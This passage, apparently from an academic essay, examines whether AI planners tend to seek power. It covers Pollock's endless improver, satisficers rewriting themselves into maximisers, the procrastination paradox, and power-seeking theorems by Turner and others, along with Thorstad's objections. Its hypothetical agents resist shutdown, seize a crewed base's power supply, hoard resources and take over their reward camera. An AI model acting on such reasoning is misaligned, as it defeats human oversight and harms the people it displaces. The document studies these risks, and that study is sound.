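Suppose the satisficer's threshold is 90 and both agents think of plans worth 60, 100 and 106, in that order. The satisficer rejects the first plan, waits until it finds the second, and keeps that one. Pollock's agent starts on the first plan, then switches to the second and later the third. It starts acting before the satisficer does and keeps looking for improvements after the satisficer has stopped.

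### Why such a planner could be dangerous

Pollock's agent keeps looking for ways to improve its master plan $M$, whether $M$ is worth 100 or 100,000. If more electricity, more computing time or a longer working life would raise that value, the agent adopts a plan to get it as soon as it finds one. The agent makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, which is one of the properties Carlsmith requires of a dangerous system. It would also need advanced capability and strategic awareness to meet his requirements, but it wouldn't need to find optimal plans. It isn't hard to work out that a bigger battery would help, and an agent that never stops planning has unlimited chances to do so.

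Several details of Pollock's theory make this worse. One is that he wants agents to plan for goals they don't have yet, discounted by the probability that those goals will arise. For example, it makes sense to bring a gun when walking through tiger country, because you might meet a tiger and would then acquire the goal of not being eaten. Similarly, a robot truck might fill its tank before it is short of fuel. Planning this way gives an agent a reason to collect means that would serve many possible goals, which is close to what Bostrom predicted on other grounds.

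Pollock also says that an agent will be unable to plan for most of the states of affairs it values. It records them as desirable and leaves them alone unless it later finds a way to achieve them. An agent's harmless past behaviour may therefore be a poor guide to what it will do after it gains new abilities, because it may have goals that it previously had no means to pursue.

Third, when Pollock criticised planners based on Markov decision processes, he pointed out that any cutoff date for a real agent's planning would be arbitrary. The agent always has some chance of surviving to a later date, and if its goals for that date are valuable enough, they can decide which plan it prefers. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of still running in a century and would then achieve things worth 1,000. That prospect adds 10 to its plan's expected value. Doubling the chance to 2% adds another 10, which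 may be more than it can gain from anything it does this week.

Finally, an agent that examines more proposals has more chances to make a bad mistake. Suppose each proposal has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a disaster that the agent mistakes for an improvement. A satisficer that finds an acceptable plan after 20 proposals has run a risk of about 2%, compared with about 63% for an endless improver that has examined 1,000. These figures assume the agent doesn't get better at spotting disasters, though a competent one presumably would. But if the chance of a mistake settles at any fixed level above zero, an agent that never stops looking will almost certainly make one eventually.

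### What has to happen before it does harm

However, the agent makes a change in the loop only if it thinks of the change, can carry it out, and estimates that the change is an improvement by its own values.

Suppose the rover works near a crewed base and shares its power supply. The rover's master plan $M$ is worth 100, and taking over the whole supply would add 6 by letting it drive further each day. If its objective gives no weight to the crew's loss, the rover takes the supply, and $M$ is then worth 106. If its objective includes a penalty of 20 for that loss, the change is worth $6 - 20 = -14$, and the rover rejects it. If the rover never comes up with the idea at step 1, it doesn't take over the supply, whatever its objective.

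These protections are not equally good. The rover's failure to think of the plan protects the crew only until the rover does think of it, and it will search again tomorrow. A plan that isn't feasible now may become feasible when the rover gets a better arm or access to the base's software. The penalty is a better protection because it works even if the rover has thought of the plan and could easily carry it out, but a large enough gain can outweigh it. If taking the supply were worth 26 to the rover, the change would again come out at plus 6, a small case of what Thorstad calls rapid swamping.

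Even a sufficient penalty can fail because of Pollock's shortcut, which is to assume that plans are independent until a problem is found. Suppose an agent has ten plans, each of which uses a tenth of the power supply and is worth 0.6. The first nine leave the crew with enough power, but all ten together cut them off. The tenth plan is therefore worth $0.6 - 20 = -19.4$. An agent using the shortcut will instead add 0.6 ten times and believe that $M$ is worth 106 when it is really worth 86. It then cuts off the crew's power even though its own values weigh against doing so.

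Pollock expects agents to search for interference of this kind, though he admits that "it remains to be seen whether it can be done efficiently". The methods he sketches check for changes in the probabilities and values that the agent's plans depend on, so they would detect harm to other people only if those values include it.

### Does endless planning mean endless acquisition?

An agent can keep looking for improvements to its plan without endlessly acquiring resources. Suppose that doubling its computing power adds 8 to the plan's value, that further doublings add 4, 2 and 1, and that acquiring each doubling subtracts 1.5. The first three doublings then have net values of 6.5, 2.5 and 0.5, and the fourth has a net value of minus 0.5. The agent acquires three doublings, for a total net gain of 9.5, and then stops acquiring computing power, although it goes on planning.

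A perfect maximiser with the same gains and costs would also buy three doublings. A satisficer with a plan worth 100 and a threshold of 105 would buy only one, since the first doubling takes it to 106.5. So in this case the endless improver acquires as much as the perfect maximiser, and the satisficer acquires less because it has a threshold.

The answer changes with the numbers:

| Each doubling adds | Each doubling costs | Doublings the agent buys |
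|---|---|---|
| 8, 4, 2, 1, … | 1.5 every time | 3 |
| 8, 4, 2, 1, … | 0.3 every time | 5 |
| 8, 4, 2, 1, … | 1.5, 3, 6, … | 2 |
| 8, 4, 2, 1, … | 1.5, 0.75, 0.375, … | no limit |
| 8 every time | 1.5, 3, 6, 12, … | 3 |
| 8 every time | 1.5 every time | no limit |

An agent will keep acquiring forever only if each further step is worth more than it costs. This can happen when gains don't diminish, unless costs catch up with them, as in the fifth row. The fourth row is more worrying. Here the gains shrink towards nothing and can never total more than 13, but the costs shrink just as fast, so doubling again is always worthwhile. All the doublings after the fourth are worth less than 1 in total, yet by the thirtieth the agent has about a billion times the computing power it started with. An agent with modest ambitions can therefore take an enormous amount if the cost it counts is low enough,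 and one reason it might be low is that somebody else bears the cost.

An agent that stops after three doublings because a fourth costs too much hasn't finished, unlike a satisficer. If hardware gets cheaper or the agent acquires a goal that needs more computation, it will reconsider the fourth doubling and may go ahead.

An agent that eventually stops acquiring resources can still behave catastrophically if it stops only after taking more than other people can safely lose. Growing to eight times its original computing power might mean adding seven machines or using most of a country's electricity, depending on how much it started with.

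### Would a threshold make the agent safe?

If the trouble is that the agent never has enough, an obvious remedy is to tell it what enough is. Stuart Armstrong objected to this in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a short post from October 2011 that heads GreaterWrong's *Satisficer* page, an index of forum posts on the subject. His argument starts from an inequality about expected utility:

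$$E(U \mid \text{an agent maximises } U) \ \geq\ E(U \mid \text{an agent satisfices } U)$$

The inequality holds because a satisficer sometimes settles for less than a maximiser would. A satisficer with a strategy that would reach its threshold could also reach it by rewriting itself as a maximiser and leaving the job to the new version. If the strategy is complicated and the agent can easily rewrite itself, rewriting itself is simpler. Armstrong concludes that unless a satisficer's designers are extremely careful to rule out every version of this trick, we should assume that it is as likely to be dangerous as a maximiser.

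The inequality shows that if a satisficer's current strategy is good enough, becoming a maximiser would be good enough too, ignoring anything lost in the rewrite and the possibility that others punish maximisers. It doesn't show that the satisficer would prefer to become one. If the threshold is 90 and the agent already has a plan worth 100, keeping the plan and rewriting itself both meet the threshold, and the agent takes whichever it happens to consider first. It is therefore too strong to say that the agent "wants" to become a maximiser. How likely it is to rewrite itself depends on how it searches, and Armstrong's remark about which route is simpler is a guess about that search.

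In some situations, though, a satisficer has a reason to change. A reader of Armstrong's post described a game show in which a contestant wants an expected nine paperclips. A coin toss decides whether she gets eight paperclips or goes on to the final, where the host offers her nine and then, if she refuses, ten. A satisficer would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects only 8.5, which is below her threshold. A maximiser would hold out for ten and so expects nine. The contestant can reach her threshold only by becoming an agent that refuses nine. If she could commit to a strategy before the toss, she wouldn't have to change herself, but she would already be playing like a maximiser.

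A simpler problem is that a threshold on *expected* value sets a minimum for how good the agent's prospects must be but doesn't limit the scale of what it attempts. A one in a billion chance of nine billion paperclips has an expected value of nine, so an agent with a threshold of nine can accept it. Some of the theorems on power-seeking also cover satisficers, so a threshold doesn't guarantee restraint even without any rewriting.

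An agent that can rewrite itself won't necessarily do so. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) assumes that an agent can make any modification to itself at any time, which is a deliberate overestimate, and proves that such an agent can be built to refrain from using this power. The paper distinguishes predictions that correctly account for how a rewrite would change the agent's later actions from predictions that ignore this. The proof counters the claim that self-modification must end in maximisation, but it concerns idealised agents and doesn't show that ordinary training would produce such restraint.

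Pollock's agent is under more direct pressure to improve itself than a satisficer is. If a better search routine adds 5 to the value of its plans and installing it subtracts 2, the installation is one more change with positive marginal expected value. A satisficer might come across the rewrite and find it acceptable, but Pollock's agent has a reason to prefer it to leaving things as they are, and would have the same reason to install the next version.

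### Goals that come and go

A rover that sees a sandstorm coming should adopt a new goal of finding shelter. Pollock argues that this goal can't be an instance of a permanent one such as "always avoid sandstorms", because a rover caught in one storm would have permanently failed at that goal and would have no reason to avoid the next. He thinks of general desires as lasting dispositions to form goals, so the rover forms the goal of finding shelter when a storm approaches and drops it once the storm has passed.

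In Pollock's theory, an agent's goals can change completely while its objective stays fixed. The rover's goals on Monday could have nothing in common with its goals on Friday, so in everyday terms it has no fixed objective. But it still compares master plans by their expected values, which come from a utility measure that the theory doesn't require it to revise. Goals are valuable states that give the search for plans a starting point.

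An agent whose goals are temporary can still do lasting harm if it expects those goals to recur. Suppose the rover shelters from a storm in the base's only garage. It keeps the crew's vehicles out until the storm passes, and then it has no reason to stay. But its disposition to seek shelter will produce the same goal in the next storm. If finding shelter takes 2 units of effort per storm and the rover expects ten more storms, a permanent claim on the garage would save it 20 units. If staking that claim takes 12 units, the rover saves 8 overall, so it stakes the claim.

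Successive improvements are guaranteed to produce better and better plans only if the utility measure stays the same. Imagine a rover whose utility depends only on rock samples on odd days and only on photographs on even days. On odd days, diverting power from the camera to the drill adds 6. On even days, diverting it back adds 6. After 100 days the rover has made 100 changes, each an improvement by that day's measure, but its power is allocated as it was at the start. If a bigger battery adds 3 by either day's measure, however, the rover gets one on the first day and never has a reason to give it up. Changing objectives can undo an agent's progress towards its ends while leaving it with all the general-purpose means it has acquired. Dropping the fixed objective therefore weakens the prediction that the agent will reshape the world to suit one goal much more than it weakens the prediction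 that the agent will accumulate power.

### An agent that never gets round to it

An endless improver might also be harmless because it never acts. Pollock answers that agents must act on the best plan found so far. This keeps an agent from waiting until its planning is finished, but the best plan so far may itself be a plan to wait.

Pollock had noticed a puzzle of this kind long before he proposed the loop. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes his 1983 example of EverBetter Wine, which improves with age forever, and asks when we should drink it. Suppose the wine's value after $n$ years is $n/(n+1)$, like the reward in the earlier stopping game. An agent that plans to drink it in year 5 can improve the plan by waiting until year 6, and in year 6 it can improve the plan again by waiting another year. If it keeps doing this, it always follows the best plan it has found and each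 change has a positive marginal expected value, but it never drinks the wine.

A small penalty for waiting solves the problem here, as discounting did in the stopping game. If the bottle has a 2% chance of breaking each year, the agent does best to drink the wine in year 7. A real machine almost always faces some penalty for waiting, since it uses electricity and its parts wear out. This solution fails if the prize grows fast enough to outweigh the penalty. If the wine doubled in value every year, a 2% chance of breakage wouldn't be enough to make the agent open it.

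An agent that keeps waiting for something better can also do harm. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a gamble in which an agent starts with two dollars and can quit or flip a coin. Heads multiplies its winnings by some factor above two. Tails ends the game, wipes out the winnings and costs the agent one dollar for every flip it has made. With a factor of three, the first flip is worth $0.5 \times 6 - 0.5 \times 1 = 2.50$ dollars, compared with 2 for quitting. Each later flip also beats quitting, by a growing margin. Under Pollock's rule, the agent therefore flips again every time, though its chance of surviving ten flips is 1 in 1,024. An agent that played this way with its own savings would ruin only itself, but one that played with a city's power grid would cause a catastrophe through a series of changes that all looked like improvements, without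 ever seeking power over anybody.

Unlike the wine drinker, who makes no error of reasoning at any single step, the agent in the *procrastination paradox* makes the error of trusting its future self. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent that wants somebody to press a button and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or wait until the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have proved that waiting is still fine. It concludes that somebody will press the button eventually in either case, so it can wait. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody presses the button.

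In their formal model, the agent's default action is to press the button, and it departs from this only if it can prove that the alternative is at least as good. This rule is stricter than Pollock's loop in requiring a proof rather than an estimate, but looser in allowing a switch to a plan that is only equally good. Pressing later is worth exactly as much as pressing now, so an agent that follows Pollock's rule would keep whichever plan it thought of first, whether that was to press now or at some later time.

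The proof that waiting is fine assumes that anything a later version of the agent proves is true. Fallenstein and Soares show that an agent can't safely assume this about versions that use the same system of logic. By Löb's theorem, a system that included this assumption about all its own proofs could prove anything, true or false. Without the assumption, an agent that reasons in standard set theory can't prove that waiting is fine, so it presses the button. But it also can't approve obviously harmless rewrites of itself, a difficulty known as the Löbian obstacle. It seems that trusting its successors enough to improve itself would also lead the agent to put off pressing the button forever.

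Weakening the trust a little at each step doesn't fully solve this. Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Procrastination Paradox*, reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about an endless series of logical theories, each of which extends ordinary arithmetic and proves that the next is sound. Such theories can be true only of number systems that contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones (0, 1, 2 and so on). Roughly, an agent could prove that someone presses the button at some step $n$, when the only $n$ that makes this true is one of the extra numbers, which no clock ever reaches.

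Fallenstein and Soares offer two partial solutions. In the first, the agent moves to a slightly weaker theory each time it rewrites itself, so an agent that starts at level seven can justify only seven rewrites. The second allows unlimited rewrites, but the agent can trust its successors only on claims that, if false, would be shown false at some definite time, such as "the AI does not destroy the world up to time $t$, for any $t$". "Someone will eventually press the button" does not qualify, because no finite wait can refute it. Claims about the agent's total discounted utility can take the required form if utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, the discount factors have a finite sum, and both the utilities and the discounts are computable. Pressing the button is then worth less the longer the agent waits, as was true of the wine when the bottle could break.

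In 2014 they considered a fully satisfying solution an open problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that results on how an agent can trust a smarter future self cover only limited decision procedures, such as satisficers that aim for a threshold of acceptability. This doesn't imply that self-improving systems will stall in practice, because today's agents don't demand proofs before they change something. How long they persist at a task has to be determined from experiments and incident records.

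Stalling would not make an agent safe either. An agent that intends to press its button later has a reason to make sure that it is still running then and that nobody removes the button first. Similarly, anyone who plans to drink the wine in a thousand years has a reason to protect it until then. An agent could put off its final goal forever and spend the whole time guarding its ability to achieve it. The people it displaced to do so would lose their power supply and never receive what the agent was built to deliver.

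## Theorems: which kinds of agent tend to seek power

Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally for instrumental convergence, which left unclear how many goals would give an agent reason to survive and gather resources. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) answered a precise version of that question in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, for agents that always follow an optimal policy in a finite Markov decision process (MDP). Later theorems replace optimality with a weaker assumption and reach a similar result.

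### Counting goals

Turner and colleagues fix the environment and vary the goal. They start with an MDP that has no rewards, which is a map of where each action leads, and ask for how many reward functions each action would be optimal. To define "most" over infinitely many reward functions, they take a list of rewards and shuffle it among the states in every possible way. One action tends to be optimal over another if, for every starting list, at least as many shuffles make the first action optimal as make the second optimal.

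Suppose a machine in a corridor can either shut itself down or enter a room and settle at any of three workbenches. Its reward depends only on where it ends up, and the four possible end points are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 in some order. There are 24 ways to assign these rewards. Shutdown is worth the most in six of them, so an optimal machine enters the room in the other 18. With 99 workbenches and 100 different rewards, shutdown would be optimal in only one in a hundred of the possible assignments.

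The proof swaps the rewards of matching states, which turns any list of rewards that makes the smaller set of futures better into one that makes the larger set better. Different lists stay different after the swap, so at least as many lists favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. For this to work for every discount factor, Turner and colleagues require the futures that follow one action to include a relabelled copy of all the futures that follow the other, and the agent must have no other route to either set. They admit that few environments are so symmetrical. If the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, they can assume less, because only the places where it can stay forever matter.

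Designers often represent shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave. If the agent has at least two other states where it could stay forever, shutting down is optimal for fewer shuffles of the reward function than ending up elsewhere. The paper illustrates this with Pac-Man. If a ghost is just to the player's left, going left leads to a single "game over" state, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible endings. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although most of them don't resemble the game's normal scoring.

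Shutdown has no special significance in the theorem, which equally implies that a robot will tend not to stay forever in the exact centre of a room. Shutdown differs from the centre in that the robot can't pass through it on the way to somewhere better.

The agent also has to care about the future. If our machine cared only about its next state, it would compare shutdown with the doorway to the room and ignore the workbenches. It would then prefer shutdown in half of the ways the rewards could be shuffled.

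### What the theorem means by power

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In an MDP, the value of the best policy measures how well an agent can do by a given reward function $R$, so they average that value over many reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; E_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the value of the best policy for $R$ from state $s$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for the current state, because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as the discount factor approaches 1.

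Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent that is shut down collects the same reward forever, so its power is the average of one such number, 1/2. If an agent can reach either of two states in one step and stay there forever, it can pick the better one, so its power is the average of the larger of two such numbers, 2/3. With three such states, its power is 3/4.

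Optimal agents do not always tend to seek power in this sense. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in a small environment where one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. The action that leads to less power is optimal with probability 2/3, and the other with probability 1/3.

For example, suppose one road leads to a distant hub that serves three towns, and another leads straight to two of them. The hub offers more choice, but if the traveller is equally likely to prefer any of the towns and dislikes delay, the direct road is better two times out of three. Power depends on how well the traveller does on average across all goals, not on how many goals favour each road.

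The best reply is that the theorems are about choices where each option leads to places the other can't reach. The direct road and the hub share two towns, so the choice between them doesn't qualify. The choice between shutdown and continued operation does qualify, at least if nobody is going to switch the machine back on. The counterexample therefore doesn't affect the shutdown result, but it refutes the general claim that whatever gives an agent more power is optimal for most goals.

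Power also depends on what the agent knows how to do. Anyone could pick the winning lottery ticket, but we wouldn't normally say that everyone has the power to win. An appendix to the paper describes an environment in which going left leads to two resting places, both easy to find. Going right leads to three, but two of them each require one exact action out of $10^{10^{10}}$ possible actions. With the random rewards above, an all-knowing agent has more power on the right (3/4 against 2/3), but an agent that will never discover those two actions has more power on the left (2/3 against 1/2). So a limited agent may seek power in different places from an ideal one, and we can't predict where it will go without knowing what it can find.

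### Two doors and an imperfect agent

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that the counting argument doesn't require an optimal agent. A version of their main example has one outcome behind door A and two behind door B. The values 3, 2 and 1 go to the three outcomes in every possible order, which gives six arrangements. Four agents choose a door:

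- a maximiser, which takes the best outcome
- an agent that always takes the worst outcome
- a satisficer, which picks at random among outcomes worth at least 2
- an agent with a fixed habit of taking A

Each row of values in the table covers two arrangements, because the two outcomes behind B can trade places.

| Value behind A | Values behind B | Maximiser | Takes the worst | Satisficer | Fixed habit |
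|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 and 1 | A | B | A or B, equally likely | A |
| 2 | 3 and 1 | B | B | A or B, equally likely | A |
| 1 | 3 and 2 | B | A | B | A |
| **Average share of B** | | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

The agent that takes the worst outcome chooses B as often as the maximiser does. The satisficer never strictly favours A, and strictly favours B in two of the six arrangements. (A caption in the paper puts this figure at two-thirds for the satisficer too, but the table above it shows two arrangements that favour B and four ties. The theorem still holds, because it ignores ties.)

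The agents that tend to choose B are *retargetable*. Roughly, a decision procedure is retargetable from A to B if, whenever its parameters make it choose A, some rearrangement of them makes it choose B. The parameters here are the values of the outcomes. The maximiser chooses A when A is worth 3, but chooses B if we swap that 3 with the value of either outcome available through B. The fixed habit isn't retargetable, because no rearrangement of the values affects it.

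If every setting that leads to A can be turned into $n$ settings that lead to B, and all the results are different, then at least $n$ times as many settings lead to B as lead to A. The maximiser chooses A in two arrangements, and changing each of them in two ways gives the four in which it chooses B. If B led to 500 outcomes, at least 500 times as many arrangements would favour B as favour A. Turner and colleagues had guessed that the tendency would grow in this way, and Turner and Tadepalli proved it.

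The theorem covers any rule that chooses among outcomes based only on their expected utilities. For example, an agent might take the best of ten randomly drawn options, or favour better outcomes without always choosing them. A *quantiliser*, which picks at random from the top few per cent of its options, has the same tendency, although some researchers propose it as a safer alternative to a maximiser.

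These results make it hard to argue that an agent is safe just because it isn't a perfect optimiser. They also show that the tendency has little to do with intelligence, since an agent that ignores values and picks one of the three outcomes at random will choose B two-thirds of the time. We wouldn't normally call that seeking power, and such an agent would be unlikely to defend its position against people. The count shows which option a decision procedure tends to choose across many goals. To predict danger, we also need to know whether the agent can carry out a difficult plan.

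### From decision rules to trained agents

Modern AI systems get their values through training rather than having them set by hand. Training takes in a reward function and produces a policy, so Turner and Tadepalli ask whether the training process itself is retargetable. If it is, changing the rewards changes the kind of agent it produces.

The test case is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player avoids traps and collects treasure. The analysis relies on reasoning, some of it informal, rather than on training agents. At the start, the player has five actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. Suppose a simple learning algorithm tries the actions, estimates the reward for each, and then repeats the best one. It will learn to do something other than climb down under at least four times as many arrangements of the rewards as those under which it learns to climb down.

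Now suppose the player will die unless it climbs down. The algorithm just described tends to get the player killed, because four of the five actions lead to death. If the rewards instead depend on what is on the screen 1,000 steps later, most arrangements favour climbing down, since a living player can reach far more screens than a dead one. So retargetability leads to survival only if the goals we vary are about later outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli consider an agent less worrying, though also less useful, if it is retargetable only over its immediate actions.

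They then compare learning algorithms by whether they can get out of the first room. DQN, from 2015, explores so poorly that it never learns to leave, whatever rewards it receives for items, so its training is not retargetable towards the rest of the game. A better algorithm might explore three more rooms. It would train an agent to stay in the first room and collect a key only if the key were worth more than the sword in one of the other rooms. Swapping the two rewards would then make the same algorithm train an agent that leaves to get the sword. Go-Explore, from 2021, is much better at exploring and is probably more retargetable still.

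This suggests that the flexibility that makes a training method useful also makes it risky. People want methods that can produce an agent for almost any task, and such methods are retargetable by design. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning, which trains agents by rewarding them, will produce power-seeking agents for most reward functions. This assumes that different rewards instil correspondingly different goals, which they support with an analogy to changing a person's reward circuitry but don't prove.

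Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, count only goals that an agent could have learned. They define the *training-compatible goal set* as the goals consistent with the rewards the agent received in training, and assume that the agent learns one of these. Under some further simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation where it can choose whether to shut down.

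Suppose training has settled how a robot ranks everything in its warehouse, but the robot now has to choose between shutdown and three rooms it has never seen. If every ranking of those four options fits the training data and the robot is equally likely to have learned any of them, there is only a one-in-four chance that it ranks shutdown first. This is a better argument than a count of all conceivable goals, because it accounts for what training has taught the robot. But it still assumes that the robot is equally likely to extend its goal to new cases in any of these ways, which would be false if training usually leads robots to accept shutdown in unfamiliar places as well as familiar ones.

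Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) base their argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* on how an agent learns what its reward is, rather than on counting goals. They imagine a box that displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera that reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's past experience fits equally well with its reward being the number on the box or the number the camera sees. It can find out which by holding a piece of paper with a higher number in front of the camera. If its reward goes up, it has learned that it can do better by controlling the camera than by improving the world.

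They assume that an advanced agent can form such hypotheses at least as well as a person, acts rationally when it is uncertain, and has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended. They also assume that the agent loses little by testing the hypotheses, has enough possible actions to take control of its reward, and can outcompete people who try to stop it. They conclude that it would probably take over the source of its reward and then use more and more resources to protect it, with catastrophic results for everyone else. The agent doesn't have to be perfect, but it has to be very capable, and its ability to overcome human opposition is one of the assumptions.

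Cohen and colleagues don't need to assume an optimal agent, but they do also need a fairly specific claim about its goal, namely that it wants the reward itself. Turner and Tadepalli point out in a footnote that reinforcement learning needn't produce an agent like that. Rewards change a network during training, but the resulting agent may pursue something else, much as a child who gets sweets for practising the piano may come to love music. Such an agent would have no obvious reason to tamper with its reward.

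### How much can we predict from random goals?

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow examines Bostrom's thesis by asking what a rational agent with randomly selected desires would tend to choose. He finds that it would tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve its current desires, and give it more choices later. He doesn't find a tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and he thinks the tendencies he does find give at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

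Thorstad reports two further points from Gallow. The first is that an agent that disempowers humanity might lose options, because it would have fewer other agents to interact with. This seems weak, because an agent could take away people's ability to switch it off and still trade or talk with them. The second, stronger point is that an agent can prefer to keep its options open without preferring to make them as secure as possible. For example, it could prefer staying on to shutting down, but be unwilling to fight a war to make its survival slightly more certain.

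Gallow also objects to definitions of power that make the thesis trivial. If power just means the ability to pursue your ends without losing anything you value, then it is obviously useful. Tarsney (2025) replies in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that even a simple definition can have consequences worth knowing.

Tarsney considers agents that maximise expected utility in decision trees, which show the agent's choices, chance events and final outcomes. He represents our ignorance of an agent's goals by a random utility function. He assumes that its probability distribution treats all outcomes alike and rules out no utility function in advance, and that the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others. A position in the tree gives the agent more power if it offers a wider range of *lotteries*, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. Our predictions depend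 on how "wider" is defined.

If one position offers every lottery that another offers and some extra ones, a random agent is more likely to choose the first position than the second. The agent may still be indifferent, because it may not want any of the extras. If the first position lets the agent get a little more of whatever it might want, the agent is almost certain to choose that position. All-purpose resources such as money or computing power come close to doing this.

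Survival also gives an agent more options, with some idealisation. A destroyed agent has no further choices, so only one lottery over outcomes remains. A surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, and it can usually get others too. An agent may also take risks to gain power. Suppose a strong position is worth 0.9 to an agent and a weak one 0.6, and trying for the strong one risks an outcome worth 0. The agent will try if the probability of that outcome is below one third.

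But few real choices look like this, because most options open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney therefore tries a looser definition, under which a position has more power if it offers a larger range of lotteries after we relabel the outcomes. Here the prediction nearly disappears. Consider these lotteries over three outcomes:

| Choice | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
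| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, then the first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, then the second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

If we swap the labels of outcomes 1 and 2, going down offers every lottery that going up does, plus one more. But outcome 3 has the same probability in every lottery, so the agent's choice depends only on whether it prefers outcome 1 or outcome 2. It goes up if it prefers outcome 1 and down if it prefers outcome 2. A random agent is equally likely to prefer either, so the extra option doesn't make it more likely to go down.

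Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but that the claim often won't help us predict what an agent will do. Any definition of power that makes it something most goals favour will leave some pairs of options unranked, and in many situations we would have to know something about the agent's goals to predict its behaviour.

He thinks the prediction is more useful if an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Suppose we score outcomes from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and one option gives the agent a 99% chance of bringing about any outcome it likes. That option is worth at least 0.99 to the agent, whatever its goal, so the agent will turn it down only if an alternative is worth at least as much.

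Defenders of the risk argument can best reply that we don't have to rank every pair of options. It would be bad enough if agents predictably resisted shutdown or took control when they had the chance, even if we couldn't predict their other choices. But predicting only that behaviour gives us little warning about an agent that is still far from having such a chance, since it must first make many ordinary choices between options that the theory can't rank.

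Tarsney's firmest prediction also depends on the agent being a maximiser, an assumption this literature has tried to avoid. A satisficer that can already reach its threshold has no reason to take a stronger position just because it could do better there.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues that the theorems don't establish catastrophic power-seeking. He focuses on Turner and colleagues' original model, but expects much of his criticism to apply to its successors.

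He calls one of his objections *premise shifting*. Turner and colleagues proved a result about shutdown, but the catastrophe argument requires agents to pursue power over humanity. Resistance to shutdown would help explain why we couldn't stop an agent that already wanted to take over, but not why it would want to take over in the first place. An agent can seek power in the theorem's sense by putting itself in a better position to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

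This is right about what Turner and colleagues proved. They only conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents will accumulate resources at the expense of others. One reply is that an agent doesn't need to want power over people to come into conflict with them. If it wants to stay on and they want to switch it off, it has a reason to stop them, even if it cares only about whales. How much harm results depends on what it takes to stop them. Blocking one command might be enough, or the agent might have to disable everyone who could issue another.

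*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, models resources more directly. As Tarsney describes the model, the agent divides resources among separate regions of the world, and what it does with them in one period determines what it has in the next. The result is closer to the claim that the catastrophe argument relies on, but it depends on detailed assumptions about how the world works.

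Thorstad also questions whether the threat is *durable*, meaning hard to fix. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, which the agent can move between freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the same theorem, most reward functions favour going in. Either we can neutralise dangerous agents by telling them about Dreamland, or a sensible agent will see little difference between counting one sheep and counting another. Thorstad has some sympathy for the second answer, but he points out that it undermines the original argument, because if the number of states in Dreamland doesn't matter, it is unclear why it should matter that shutdown is only one state.

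The best reply is to count outcomes that could differ in value under the agent's goal, rather than states. Turner and Tadepalli do this in part of their analysis of *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards depend on the items the player holds. A Dreamland with a million rooms and no items would add only one outcome, an empty inventory. Similarly, a system that wants to cure cancer wouldn't be working on a cure in any Dreamland state, but staying in operation would still offer it several outcomes it cares about.

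This answers the puzzle, but we have to specify what sort of thing the agent cares about before we can count. The theorem doesn't determine this choice, and a different choice can reverse the result. For an agent that enjoys variety in its own internal processes, Dreamland might be the larger set.

The deepest objection is what Thorstad calls the *motivational inertness* of shuffling. An agent acts on the values it has, even if most rearrangements of those values would lead it to act differently. Thorstad imagines that he can help an old lady cross the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he nearly became one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options doesn't make him more dangerous either, although most rearrangements would then favour a crime.

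Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They note that designers try to specify good reward functions, which makes some arrangements more likely than others, but add that it may be hard to specify a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

In the two-door example, a maximiser chooses A with probability 1/3 if all six arrangements are equally likely. If training makes each arrangement that favours A ten times as likely as each of the others, that probability rises to $20/(20+4)$, or about 83%. We now expect the agent to choose A, even though it is exactly as retargetable as before.

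With 500 outcomes behind B, the same tenfold advantage would leave A with a probability of only about 2%. So the number of alternatives can matter a lot if training gives each good arrangement a fixed advantage. Thorstad's example suggests that moral learning works differently. Someone who learns not to harm old ladies learns to avoid robbery, blackmail and murder together, so a longer list of possible crimes hardly makes harm more likely.

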